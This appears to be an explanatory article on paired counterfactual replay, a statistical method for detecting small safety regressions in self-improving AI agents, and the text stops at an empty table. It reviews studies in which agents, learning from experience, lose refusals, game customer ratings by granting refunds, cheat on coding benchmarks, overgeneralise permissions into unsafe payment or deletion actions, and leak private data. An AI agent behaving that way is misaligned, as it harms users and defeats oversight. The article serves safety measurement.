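# Paired counterfactual replay for measuring small behavioural changes in self-improving AI agents

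## How an agent that learns from experience can change for the worse unnoticed

Paired counterfactual replay is a method for measuring small changes in the behaviour of an AI agent that learns from its own work. An AI agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, that acts through software tools over many steps. Suppose someone asks it to move a meeting. The model writes a command to search the calendar, the surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input text, and the model writes its next command from all the text so far. This loop may repeat twice or two hundred times. An *episode* is one task from start to finish, including everything the agent saw and did.

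A plain language model carries nothing over from one episode to the next. Its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay fixed. Users don't want to repeat themselves every day, so developers now build agents that keep something from each task and use it in the next.

### How an agent changes itself

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, sort these changes into four routes: memory, workflow, tools and the model itself.

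An agent with memory writes a note after a task, and the software gives that note to the model when a similar task comes up. The note may hold a fact about a user or a procedure summarised from earlier runs. Agents also edit their stored notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. In "semantic drift", facts become distorted as the agent summarises its own summaries. In "procedural drift", an inferior way of working becomes a habit because the agent keeps reusing it. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but it helps explain how memory differs from ordinary document lookup. A mistake in lookup spoils one answer, while a mistake in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting stays there, and other mistakes can build on it.

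An agent may also rewrite its prompts (the standing instructions the model reads before each task) or its workflow (the order in which it drafts, checks and combines answers). It may save a script it wrote for one job and reuse it for the next. Some systems also keep training the model's weights, often on practice tasks the model made up itself. Nobody can read a change in the weights the way they can read a note or a script.

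Shao and colleagues represent the agent as a bundle θ of model, memory, tools and workflow. After each task, an update rule f turns it into θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where τ is the record of what happened and r is the feedback. Designers choose f to make the agent better at its tasks, but f usually has no term for whether the agent stays as careful as it was.

A *version* here means a frozen copy of the agent at one date, including its model weights, prompts, memory, learned skills and tool settings. Any of these can alter behaviour, so two versions with the same weights can still act differently.

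### Harm without an attacker

Much of the research on agent security concerns attackers who plant malicious text where an agent will read it. Shao and colleagues instead tested whether an agent could go wrong through its own self-improvement, which they call "misevolution". For three of the four routes, they ran a safety test, let the agent improve itself, then ran the same test again. Such tests yield either a *harm rate*, the share of episodes in which a fixed test or grader finds the harmful behaviour, or, conversely, a refusal rate, the share in which the agent refuses. The table gives refusal rates on one such test, which consists of 160 requests to write malicious code.

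| Route | What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A coding agent distilled strategies from three rounds of software repair | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | An optimiser reworked the agent's steps over 20 rounds of programming exercises | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Weights | A small coding model trained on tasks of its own making | 31.3% | 0.6% |

The three rows involve different models, so they can't be used to rank the routes by danger. The change was also smaller on some tests. On HarmBench, a general set of harmful requests, the self-trained model in the last row went from 70.5% safe answers to 63.5%. The workflow result is unusual because the final workflow looked harmless. It had the model answer three times and then combined the answers. The combining step tended to favour the more detailed answer, which could be the more dangerous one when the request was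 for malware.

Tools needed a different set-up, in which the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent might write a tool for it. The second was the same sort of job with a security trap, such as an archive containing a malicious file path. Averaged over eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. There is no "before" figure to compare this with, so it is better evidence that agents write and reuse risky code than that they got worse.

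The decline can be slow or sudden. Self-training wore safety down bit by bit over 200 training steps. In a simulated customer-service job, by contrast, an agent with a growing memory held steady and then collapsed around round 60. The logs showed that it had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to good ratings. (Each checkpoint rested on ten test queries, so the exact shape of that curve is not worth much.)

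Experience gathered only from harmless tasks can make an agent more likely to carry out harmful ones. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather such experience, with the weights fixed, and then tested them on 100 harmful tasks in a web browser. GPT-4o's rate of complying with the harmful tasks rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of matching length, the rates were 38% and 17%, which suggests that the increase came from the content of the experience rather than the length of the prompt. Their explanation is that the stored successful runs show the agent how to complete tasks but include hardly any examples of refusing one.

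Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied a less noticeable failure, in which the agent performs the right task with the wrong settings. In one scenario, the agent has a memory that the user likes to skim novels, and later sets the validation mode for a large product catalogue merge to "quick" when the job needs "comprehensive". They built 105 such scenarios across seven professional fields and ran each under three conditions: no memories, five or six neutral memories about the user's private life, and five or six biased memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories matched the biased ones in length, format and detail, which separates the effect of what a memory contains from the effect of having memories at all. A rule-based scorer counted how many critical settings changed to a worse value than the agent chose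 without memory.

Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the critical settings got worse with neutral memories, compared with 38% to 83% with biased memories. All eight models showed this gap. Some of this gap comes from shared vocabulary, as when a memory about "quick" reading affects a setting called "quick". When the researchers moved memories to scenarios that shared no such words with them, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of the effect but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%, so wording explains much of the effect for some models.

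Those memories came from the researchers' own pipeline, but in *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues had the agents write their own. During trivial coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, a simulated user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. Liang's team then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task, such as changing a payment run, where a quick check would have revealed a reason to ask first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in under 1% of these episodes without memory and in 66% to 81% with its notes, depending on the set of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the range with notes was 35% to 58%. Raters found that 93% of the notes were broader than the instruction behind them, turning permission for one chore into general permission.

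Models differ a lot in how much experience changes their behaviour. On a coding benchmark that can only be passed by cheating, notes from legitimate repair work raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's rate hardly changed.

### From large effects to small ones

These effects are large because the researchers set out to provoke them. Liang and colleagues chose test tasks outside anything the notes should have covered. Dabas and colleagues had a language model refine each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible, and they describe their benchmark as a worst-case stress test that measures susceptibility rather than prevalence. Tests like these can show that a failure is possible, but they show very little about how often it happens in ordinary use.

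Owners also tend to notice large failures quickly. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes an email agent that deleted over two hundred messages in February 2026 when it was only supposed to review them. The agent had lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when the software compressed its history.

A longer experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to the hard case. An agent built on the open model Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 steps of harmless tasks, and its harm rate on a safety benchmark rose from about 52% to a little over 55%. The researchers rule out chance because the rate never returned to its starting point. That is some evidence, but it leaves room for doubt, even with a rise of about three percentage points on a benchmark designed to expose unsafe behaviour. Repeated tests of an agent whose memory carries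 over are not independent, and a first measurement that was low by chance would make all the later ones look like a rise.

A hypothetical office agent illustrates an even smaller change. It handles email, calendars and shared documents for a mid-sized company. Occasionally it discloses information to someone who should not have it, such as a salary in a forwarded thread or one client's prices in a reply to another client. It does this in 2.0% of episodes in January and 2.5% in July, after six months of learning on the job. Nobody attacked the agent or replaced its model during that time. It saved notes such as "people like to have the whole thread attached", each of which was sensible when the agent wrote it.

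The *effect*, written δ, is the later version's harm rate minus the earlier version's, measured on the same episodes. Here δ is 0.5 percentage points, or one extra disclosure in every 200 episodes. No single employee would notice this increase, but a vendor whose agent runs 10,000 episodes a day across many companies would cause 50 more disclosures a day than it did in January.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes on one diabetic patient and later includes her details in a reply to another. When they tested office assistants on fixed requests, violations due to memory became more common as the assistants accumulated harmless history.

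The company should read the agent's notes every month, but that won't be enough to tell whether the agent's behaviour has got worse. Liang and colleagues rated how far each note overstepped the original instruction and found that the ratings did not consistently predict how often the agent went on to act unsafely. The note about attaching threads looks fine, but its effects depend on how the model uses it and in which episodes, which the company can only see by running the agent.

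### Why a chart of live incidents cannot settle it

The number of wrongful disclosures each month can rise even when the agent has not changed, so a monthly count can't reliably show whether the agent is getting worse.

Suppose the agent discloses something it shouldn't in 1.5% of routine requests and 6.5% of requests about personnel, and that neither rate changes. In January a tenth of the work concerns personnel, so the overall rate is 2.0%. In July the annual pay reviews raise that share to a fifth, and the overall rate becomes 2.5%. This matches the rise in the example, though the agent has not got worse. A drop in personnel requests could likewise hide a real decline in the agent's behaviour. The problem also arises with real email. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through an Enron employee's old mailbox, violations rose both with memory and without it.

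The tools change as well. In March the company's mail program starts to suggest recipients, and more messages go to the wrong person. In May the IT department adds a warning before external messages are sent, and the errors drop. A chart of these errors includes both effects and provides no way to subtract them.

Chance can also hide a decline. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 episodes a month, the mix of work stays the same, and the agent's underlying disclosure rate rises by half a percentage point. The company should expect about 20 disclosures in January and 25 in July. But monthly counts of this size typically differ from their average by four or five, so about one time in four July's count would be no higher than January's. A conventional comparison of two separate samples would need roughly 14,000 episodes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

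Paired counterfactual replay runs the January and July versions of the agent on the same recorded episodes, with the same randomness where possible, and compares the two runs in each pair. Both versions get the same requests, mailbox and tools, so a difference between the runs should come from the change in the agent or from any randomness the replay failed to remove.

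## What the comparison estimates and how to build a fair pair

A *replay* runs a version of the agent on the starting point or a stretch of an earlier recorded episode. Suppose an employee asked the office agent to update a supplier about a late order. The agent searched the mailbox, opened a long email thread, drafted a reply and sent it. Far down the thread, a colleague had mentioned another client's prices. Before comparing the January and July versions on this case, the company has to decide how much of the episode to replay.

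### Three ways to replay an episode

Next-step replay takes the least compute. Each version receives the record up to a chosen point, such as just after the agent opened the thread, and produces only the next action. Here that action is the draft, which shows whether the version quotes the whole thread.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used next-step replay at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a candidate model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Over three releases, the predicted rates of misbehaviour followed the rates in real use quite closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

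Next-step replay puts both versions in exactly the same situation, even if one of them might never have reached it. If the July version has learned to open whole threads where the January version opened single messages, a record with the thread already open hides that difference. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns in early experiments, but those experiments used chats. An agent's bad habits may show up in which files it opens three steps before anything goes wrong.

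A tester can instead run each version from the beginning and answer its tool calls from the log. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, call this "mock" replay. In their example, an agent investigates a database failure by checking the network names and then the servers. A newer model gets the same tool results, and the tester compares what the two models concluded at each step. They plan to try this on 50 incidents but report no results yet.

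A log contains responses only to the requests the original agent made. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes a tool that records all of an agent's network traffic and later answers the same requests from the record, with no outside connection. The tool reproduced the original behaviour in all 250 test replays. Comparing two versions is harder than repeating a run, because the new version may search for "supplier invoice" where the old one searched for "late order", and the log has no result for the new search.

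The most complete option is whole-episode replay. The tester restores the environment, including the mailbox, calendar and documents, to its state at the start of the episode and lets each version work to the end. This shows the consequences of every choice but needs the most resources. Vispute and Kadam describe a different method, "live" replay, which carries out the original plan on today's systems. They recommend it for checking whether a fault is gone, but they expect it to give different results because the world has changed. It would therefore be a poor way to compare a January log with a July run.

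Testers can also mix recorded and live parts. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents software for testing bug fixes. It records an agent at each "boundary", a point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route. In "cut-point replay", the tester picks which boundaries run live, and the software fills in the rest from the record. In one of the paper's six incidents, a trading agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. The test takes the model's faulty order from the record and runs the trading tool live, once with a new limit on order size and once without. The tool blocks the order only with the limit.

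If the tester fills in every boundary from the record, the trading tool never runs, so the test can't tell a good fix from a bad one. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the fixed tools and checked which ones altered a test's verdict. Cut-point tests reacted to 51 and fully recorded tests to none. (Most of the rest made no difference on the recorded input, and none let the unsafe action through.)

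The same logic applies to comparing versions of an agent. Everything that belongs to each version has to run live, including the model, the memory lookup and any scripts the agent wrote for itself. If the software filled in the memory lookup from the record, the July version would work from January's notes.

Chronicle gives the third call to a tool the third recorded output, and it stops if the number of calls differs from the record. Counting calls catches an extra search, but it misses calls made in a different order and searches that used different words. The six incidents used simulated models, so they don't show how well the method works with a real model's randomness.

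### The average effect and the number of changed episodes

Suppose the company replays 10,000 episodes and finds harm rates of exactly 2.0% for the January version and 2.5% for the July version. It might then ask two questions that sound alike: how much did the harm rate change, and how many episodes did the update change?

The table shows why the answers differ. In each inner cell, the left number applies if the versions' harmful episodes overlap as much as possible, and the right number applies if they don't overlap at all.

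| | July harmful | July harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January harmful | 200 or 0 | 0 or 200 | 200 |
| January harmless | 50 or 250 | 9,750 or 9,550 | 9,800 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

The effect δ is 50 extra disclosures per 10,000 episodes whether the two versions' harmful episodes overlap fully or not at all. But the overlap changes the number of *discordant pairs*, the episodes on which only one version behaves harmfully. With full overlap there are 50, and the update caused a disclosure in all of them. With no overlap there are 450, and the update caused a disclosure in 250 and prevented one in 200.

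The overlap depends partly on how the tester handles randomness. A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same version can disclose something in one run and not in the next. Suppose the risk on one episode is 2.0% for the January version and 2.5% for the July version. The tester could draw one random number between 0 and 1 for both versions, and count a disclosure for the January version if the number is below 0.020 and for the July version if it is below 0.025. The two results would then differ in 0.5% of runs. If the tester instead counts a disclosure for the July version when the number is above 0.975, its risk is still 2.5%, but the results differ in 4.5% of runs. With a separate random number for each version, they differ in 4.4%.

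Each of these rules is a *coupling*, a rule that generates two random outcomes jointly without changing the distribution of either. The average difference is the same under every coupling because it equals the difference of the two averages, and each average depends on only one version. The share of discordant pairs, however, depends on the coupling. If the two harm rates, p and q, add up to less than 1, that share can be anything from the gap between p and q up to p + q.

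So the company can report 50 more disclosures per 10,000 episodes without defending its choice of coupling, but to report that the update harmed 250 clients and spared 200 others, it must explain how it matched the random draws and why that matching is the right one. The coupling also affects how noisy the estimate of the average is, and therefore how many episodes the company needs.

### What "counterfactual" means without the original random draws

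People who read a log tend to ask about a single case. For example, if the agent sent a supplier a safe reply on 14 January, what would the July version have sent? The answer depends on the random draws behind the January reply, which an ordinary log of messages and tool calls doesn't include.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, studied this problem for treatment policies learned by a computer. They use a structural causal model, which treats each outcome as a fixed function of its known causes and a hidden random input. To answer a "what if" question, the analyst works out which hidden inputs fit what happened, swaps in the new policy, and runs the model with those inputs.

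Several causal models can fit the same data but give different answers. In an example adapted from Oberst and Sontag, an agent chooses among four actions, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%. After an update, the probabilities are 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. In the logged run, the old agent chose B.

The agent could choose by laying the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picking a random point. The old agent chose B, so the point would lie between 0.25 and 0.5. With the same point, the updated agent would have chosen C if the actions are laid out in the order A, B, C, D, but D if the order is A, B, D, C. Both orders give every action the right probability before and after the update, so no amount of data can show which one is correct.

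C is also a strange answer, since the update made C less likely and did not change B's probability. Oberst and Sontag rule out such switches with a condition called "counterfactual stability". Roughly, the outcome can move from B to another action only if the update raised that action's probability by a larger factor than B's. That leaves B and D as possible answers here. They show that a known sampling rule, the Gumbel-max trick, meets the condition. The trick adds an independent random number to the logarithm of each action's probability and picks the action with the highest total. An analyst who has only the logged action can draw random numbers that would have produced it and reuse them for the new version.

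With only two outcomes, harmful and harmless, the condition implies an older assumption called monotonicity, which says that if the update raises the risk on an episode, it never prevents a disclosure there. If the update also raised the risk on every episode, the left-hand numbers in the table would follow from monotonicity. But no data can test these assumptions, as Oberst and Sontag point out. An agent that has spent six months collecting notes has probably become more careful with some requests and less careful with others.

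The aim was to find cases worth a doctor's attention by splitting the average difference between two policies into differences for individual patients. The split depends on the causal model, but the individual differences always average to the same overall difference. For the office agent, this means a discordant pair is a good reason to read an episode closely, but it doesn't prove that the update changed the outcome.

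Paired replay runs both versions again from the same starting point with new draws, so it doesn't need to recover the January draws. It therefore estimates how each version tends to handle the episode, which is a slightly different question. If the company cares about a particular episode, it can run each version on it many times. If the January version discloses the prices in none of 50 runs and the July version does in 45, the update clearly matters for that episode, however the draws are coupled.

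### Rules for a fair pair

The company should run both the January and July versions, even though January's outcomes are already in its log, because the replay set-up can itself change behaviour. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would commit one kind of cheating, "calculator hacking", in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why their predictions were wrong, they re-ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the result with its real record. Most of the largest errors came from the replay set-up, not from the use of older conversations.

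With a set-up like that, a company that compared January's log with July's replays could see a twentyfold improvement that never happened. Replaying both versions removes this false improvement. But if the set-up suppresses a harm so completely that it never appears in replay, the comparison will show no change even if the harm has become more common.

The company also should not choose episodes by their logged outcome. Suppose it picks the 200 episodes in which the January version disclosed something, because those seem the most informative. If the January version had the same 2% risk in every episode, it would disclose something in about four of those 200 on a second run, and the July version would in about five. Comparing July's five with the 200 in the log would suggest a large improvement, although the agent has got worse. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of a group chosen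 for an extreme result to be less extreme the next time.

Running both versions on the 200 episodes fixes that mistake but leaves another. Real episodes differ in risk, and these 200 overrepresent the situations that the January version handled badly. Situations that only the July version handles badly will seldom be among them. Williams and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. OpenAI has a set of test prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by at least half, these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Replay on an ordinary sample of conversations got 92% right for the same categories. (Replay was less impressive at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it beat the simple guess that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories.)

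A company that wants more risky episodes in its sample can select them by a feature fixed before the agent acted, such as whether the request concerned personnel. It then has to weight the results by how common each type of request is in ordinary work.

Each version must also be complete and frozen. If the agent finds its notes through a search index that keeps changing, or uses a script that it has rewritten, the saved version must include the index and script as they were at the time, along with the model weights and notes.

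Replays must not change the version either. If the July version saves a note after the first replayed episode, a slightly different agent handles the second, and by the thousandth the company is no longer testing the July version. Some agents need to write notes to finish a task, so the tester can give them a temporary copy of the memory and delete that copy after each episode. For tools that send or delete things, Chawla and Koul advise pointing them at a sandbox, an isolated copy where they can do no damage.

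Finally, neither version should have learned from the episodes in the test. The supplier's request was new to the January version, but the July version may have a note about it, perhaps with the employee's complaint. The July version could then look careful because it remembers this one correction, or careless because it copies the old reply. In an example of such copying from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a student asked a university office to confirm a course waiver, and the agent repeated an approval from its memory, including the class times and a registration deadline of July 20.

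The simplest solution is to use episodes from after both versions were frozen. If the company freezes the July version at the end of July, it can test both versions on August's requests. It could also set aside a random tenth of all episodes from January onwards and stop the agent from saving anything about them. The agent may still have notes on another message from the same thread, so setting aside whole threads or clients is safer.

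### A test with memory snapshots and a twin without memory

The study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues is a useful test of these rules because it measures how an agent changes as its memory grows. It began with the Enron mailbox mentioned earlier, where violations accumulated both with and without memory. The 1,867 emails run from January 2000 to August 2001, when the company was nearing collapse and its mail was becoming more sensitive. The researchers plotted a running total, which can only go up, so the rise proves little on its own. But the agent without memory had learned nothing, so its violations must have come from the emails and the model.

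The researchers therefore stopped following the stream and used fixed test requests, which they call probes. They filled the agent's memory with the first 200 interactions, froze it so the agent couldn't save anything new, and ran 40 probes. Then they reset the agent and ran the same 40 probes with the first 400 interactions in memory, then the first 600, and so on. They also ran each probe on a twin, the same model with no memory.

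They did this with eight memory designs on the Enron mail and on two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. On the invented streams, the rate of violations they attributed to memory rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for designs that search widely through old material. It stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, for a design that returns only the most recent items. The Enron rates were lower but showed the same pattern.

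Older interactions might matter because of their number or their order. To separate the two, the researchers shuffled the history, first in blocks of 50 interactions and then completely. Most of the rise remained after both shuffles, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than the order. But one design, which arranges memories in a tree, had much lower rates after the complete shuffle.

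The team also tested two agents that work directly on a user's computer, OpenClaw and SecLaw, on 20 software tasks. Each agent had a note from an earlier session with instructions that would expose a password or key if followed. The researchers kept this note fixed and added 0 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless work history around it. Violations increased with the amount of history in all seven combinations of model and agent. With GPT-5.4, the violation rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. These rates are two and six tasks out of 20, so they are rough estimates. The scoring is more reliable than in the office tests because the researchers planted unique passwords and searched for them in everything the agent produced.

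For the office agents, the researchers chose "hard" probes, on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot run. They say that the rates therefore do not describe ordinary use, and report that randomly chosen probes show the same upward trend at a lower level. It is unclear from the paper whether the probes came from the same streams that filled the memory. If they did, part of the rise could come from the agent meeting cases already stored in its memory.

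### Why changes in both directions have to count

Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute a violation to memory if the response with memory is unsafe, the twin's response is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something in the memory. They don't count cases in which only the twin's response is unsafe.

Suppose memory has no effect, and each response is unsafe with probability p, independently of the other. The probability that the response with memory is unsafe and the twin's is safe is then p(1−p). Because the rule counts only these cases, it would wrongly attribute harm to memory in 9% of pairs at p = 10% and in 25% at p = 50%. The opposite case is equally likely, so subtracting those cases would bring the result to zero on average.

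Two features of the study might prevent this. Both runs used the same "fixed decoding parameters", but the paper gives no temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks words) and no random seed, so the runs could still differ by chance. An appendix also describes the comparison with the twin as optional, while the main text treats it as part of the definition.

The tracing requirement helps more, because it excludes cases where the agent makes a promise it has no authority to make but nothing in memory resembles that promise. But a match with memory doesn't prove that memory was the cause. In one case from the registrar stream, both responses made the same unauthorised commitments, and the automated judge flagged only the one with memory. Matches also become easier to find as the agent retrieves more text, which could add to the upward trend.

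In the study's quality check, a human annotator reviewed 855 pairs of responses and found 83 unsafe responses from the twin and 177 from the agent with memory. If memory had no effect and every case had the twin's 9.7% risk of an unsafe response, the rule without the tracing requirement would still have attributed about 75 violations to memory by chance, close to the 81 memory-induced violations the annotator counted. This suggests the rule could be unreliable, but 75 is close to a worst case because the number would be lower if the risk were concentrated in a few probes that nearly always fail.

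The difference between the two totals in the same review is better evidence, because chance is as likely to raise it as to lower it. That difference is 94 pairs, or 11 percentage points, so memory does seem to have made these agents less safe. It is also larger than 81, so the tracing requirement must have excluded at least 13 pairs in which only the response with memory was unsafe.

The size of the published rates is less certain. The automated judge attributed the difference to memory in 161 pairs, but the human agreed in only 81 of them. On the registrar stream, agreement was 29%. The upward trend is harder to dismiss. The twin has no memory, so its risk should be the same at every step, and randomness alone would add a constant amount. A simpler analysis would compare the unsafe responses at two memory sizes, probe by probe, and count changes in both directions.

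*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with a similar one-directional score. The detector is meant to identify which of an agent's memories is making it misbehave. It uses a *fork*, which restores the agent's state just before an action and lets the agent continue live from there. One branch keeps all its memories, while in the other a language model has rewritten a single memory to remove anything harmful. Both branches use the same model, tool state and random seed, and run to the end of the task.

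DriftGuard records whether the next action changed, in either direction. Its three other measures count only improvements: a successful attack that disappears, a rule violation that disappears, or a failed task that succeeds. If rewriting a memory causes a new violation, they don't count it. Pan and colleagues chose this design because they want to know whether the original memory did harm.

They run each comparison three times and take a majority vote, since the order of memories and other details can still vary. If a single comparison wrongly flags a harmless memory 9% of the time, the vote will wrongly flag it about 2% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. If the single-comparison rate is 25%, the vote only lowers it to about 16%. In their tests, detection improved from one replay to three, then levelled off.

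That suits a search for poisoned memories, which often have large effects, but it would be wrong for measuring the office agent. A vote would almost never detect a note that leads to a disclosure in one run out of ten, yet thousands of such episodes could produce the whole rise from 2.0% to 2.5%. To measure a small effect, the company should keep every result, including the episodes on which the July version did better, and subtract one count from the other.

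## How many episodes pairing saves

The company subtracts January's count of disclosures from July's, but chance affects both counts, so another sample of episodes would give a somewhat different answer. The usual measure of how much the answer varies between samples is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The number of episodes a test needs is proportional to this variance.

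### How shared episodes cancel noise

Let σ_A² be the variance of the January version's results across episodes, and σ_B² the same for the July version. If each version handles its own independent sample of n episodes, the difference between the two averages has variance (σ_A² + σ_B²)/n. The variances add because chance errors in one sample don't systematically cancel those in the other.

If both versions handle the same n episodes, a difficult episode tends to trip up both, and subtraction removes what they have in common. The variance is then

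(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. When both versions have the same variance σ², this simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, compared with 2σ²/n for separate samples. Pairing therefore reduces the number of episodes by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 for a correlation of 0.5 and 10 for a correlation of 0.9.

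The correlation depends on which sources of randomness the two runs share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits a model's score on a question into the average it would get over many attempts and a random remainder from the single attempt. Two models often find the same questions hard, so their averages are correlated. But the remainders are drawn separately, so pairing on questions alone can't cancel them. An agent's score can also depend on chance events in its environment, such as a search that times out. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes four sources of variation in test results: sampling, hardware, the environment and the grading.

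Suppose that 60% of the variance comes from the scenario (the request and the starting state), 20% from chance events in the environment and 20% from the model's random choice of words. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Running both versions on the same scenarios removes the 60%, so the comparison needs only 40% as many episodes, or 2.5 times fewer. If the two runs also share the same chance events, it needs only 20% as many, or 5 times fewer. The calculation assumes that the three parts add up and that both versions respond to them in the same way, which can't be exactly true if the update changed anything.

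### The formula for a yes-or-no harm

An episode is either harmful or harmless, so the difference within a pair can only be +1, 0 or −1. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the July version is harmful, and c the share in which only the January version is. The average difference is δ = b − c. The squared difference is 1 when the two outcomes differ and 0 otherwise, so its average is b + c, and the variance of the difference is b + c − δ².

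To plan the test, the company has to choose two error rates. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change in either direction when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the size it cares about. The second figure is the test's *power*. The typical chance error in an estimate is its standard error, the square root of the variance divided by n. An estimate passes the 5% test if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of pairs:

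n = 7.85 (b + c − δ²) / δ²

The 7.85 comes from squaring 2.80 before rounding it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked an equivalent formula on three pairs of real models by drawing many samples of the recommended size. The tests detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

### McNemar's test

After the replays, the company needs to test whether the discordant pairs lean one way by more than chance would explain. The standard choice is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It ignores every pair in which the two versions agree. If the harm rate hasn't changed, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way. The test divides the difference between the two counts of discordant pairs by the square root of their sum.

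*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children whom doctors checked for oversensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had the problem only afterwards and one had it only before. The test statistic is (7 − 1)/√8, or 2.12, which is above 1.96. The p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if nothing has changed, is 0.034.

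That figure relies on a normal approximation. The exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives 0.070, which would lead to the opposite conclusion. Fagerland and colleagues compared the versions across 9,595 combinations of sample size and risk, with up to 100 pairs. The exact test was too cautious, with a false-alarm rate that averaged 2% when 5% was allowed. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives 0.039 for the children, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their comparison.

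### The numbers for the office agent

With separate samples and harm rates of 2.0% and 2.5%, the variance is 0.020 × 0.980 + 0.025 × 0.975, or about 0.044. Multiplying this by 7.85 and dividing by δ², where δ is 0.005, gives about 13,800 episodes for each version.

The number of pairs needed depends on the *noise floor* η, the share of pairs that are discordant when a version is compared with itself. The company can measure η by replaying one version twice. Suppose η is 1%. Chance then makes 0.5% of pairs discordant in each direction, and the update adds 0.5% in which only the July version is harmful. So b is 1.0%, c is 0.5%, and the company needs about 4,700 pairs. Without noise, b would be 0.5%, c would be zero, and the company would need about 1,600 pairs.

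The table extends this to larger and smaller effects, starting from a harm rate of 2.0%.

| Effect (δ) | Separate samples, episodes per version | Pairs, noise floor 1% | Pairs, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 3,800 | 1,600 | 780 |
| 0.5 points | 13,800 | 4,700 | 1,600 |
| 0.25 points | 52,200 | 15,700 | 3,100 |

Each pair takes two runs, so 4,700 pairs mean 9,400 replays, compared with 27,600 for separate samples.

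With no noise, b + c equals δ and the formula reduces to about 7.85/δ, so halving the effect doubles the number of pairs. With a noise floor, b + c stays above η however small the effect is. Once the floor is much larger than the effect, the number of pairs is close to 7.85η/δ², and halving the effect nearly quadruples it. Reducing the noise floor therefore greatly reduces the number of pairs needed to measure small changes.

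The "no noise" column also assumes that the update never prevents a disclosure. If the update makes the agent safer on some requests and more dangerous on others, c rises because of a real change in behaviour, but the effect on the sample size is the same as if noise had raised it. In the extreme case where the two versions are never both harmful in the same pair, b + c is 4.5% and the company needs about 14,100 pairs, slightly more than with separate samples.

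Even with 80% power, the estimated size of the change is quite uncertain. If the company ran 4,700 pairs with a 1% noise floor and found a rise of 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.85 points.

### Where the noise floor comes from

Suppose the two runs use the same scenario but independent random draws, and the version's probability of harm in that scenario is p. Each direction of disagreement then has probability p(1 − p), as in the comparison with the twin without memory, so the noise floor is the average of 2p(1 − p) over all scenarios. Wang (2025) derives the same expression for the variance when a model is compared with itself, in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

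The noise floor can therefore vary widely even when the average harm rate is 2%. The next table shows how many pairs the company would need to detect the 0.5-point rise if it matched only scenarios.

| How the 2% risk is spread | Noise floor | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
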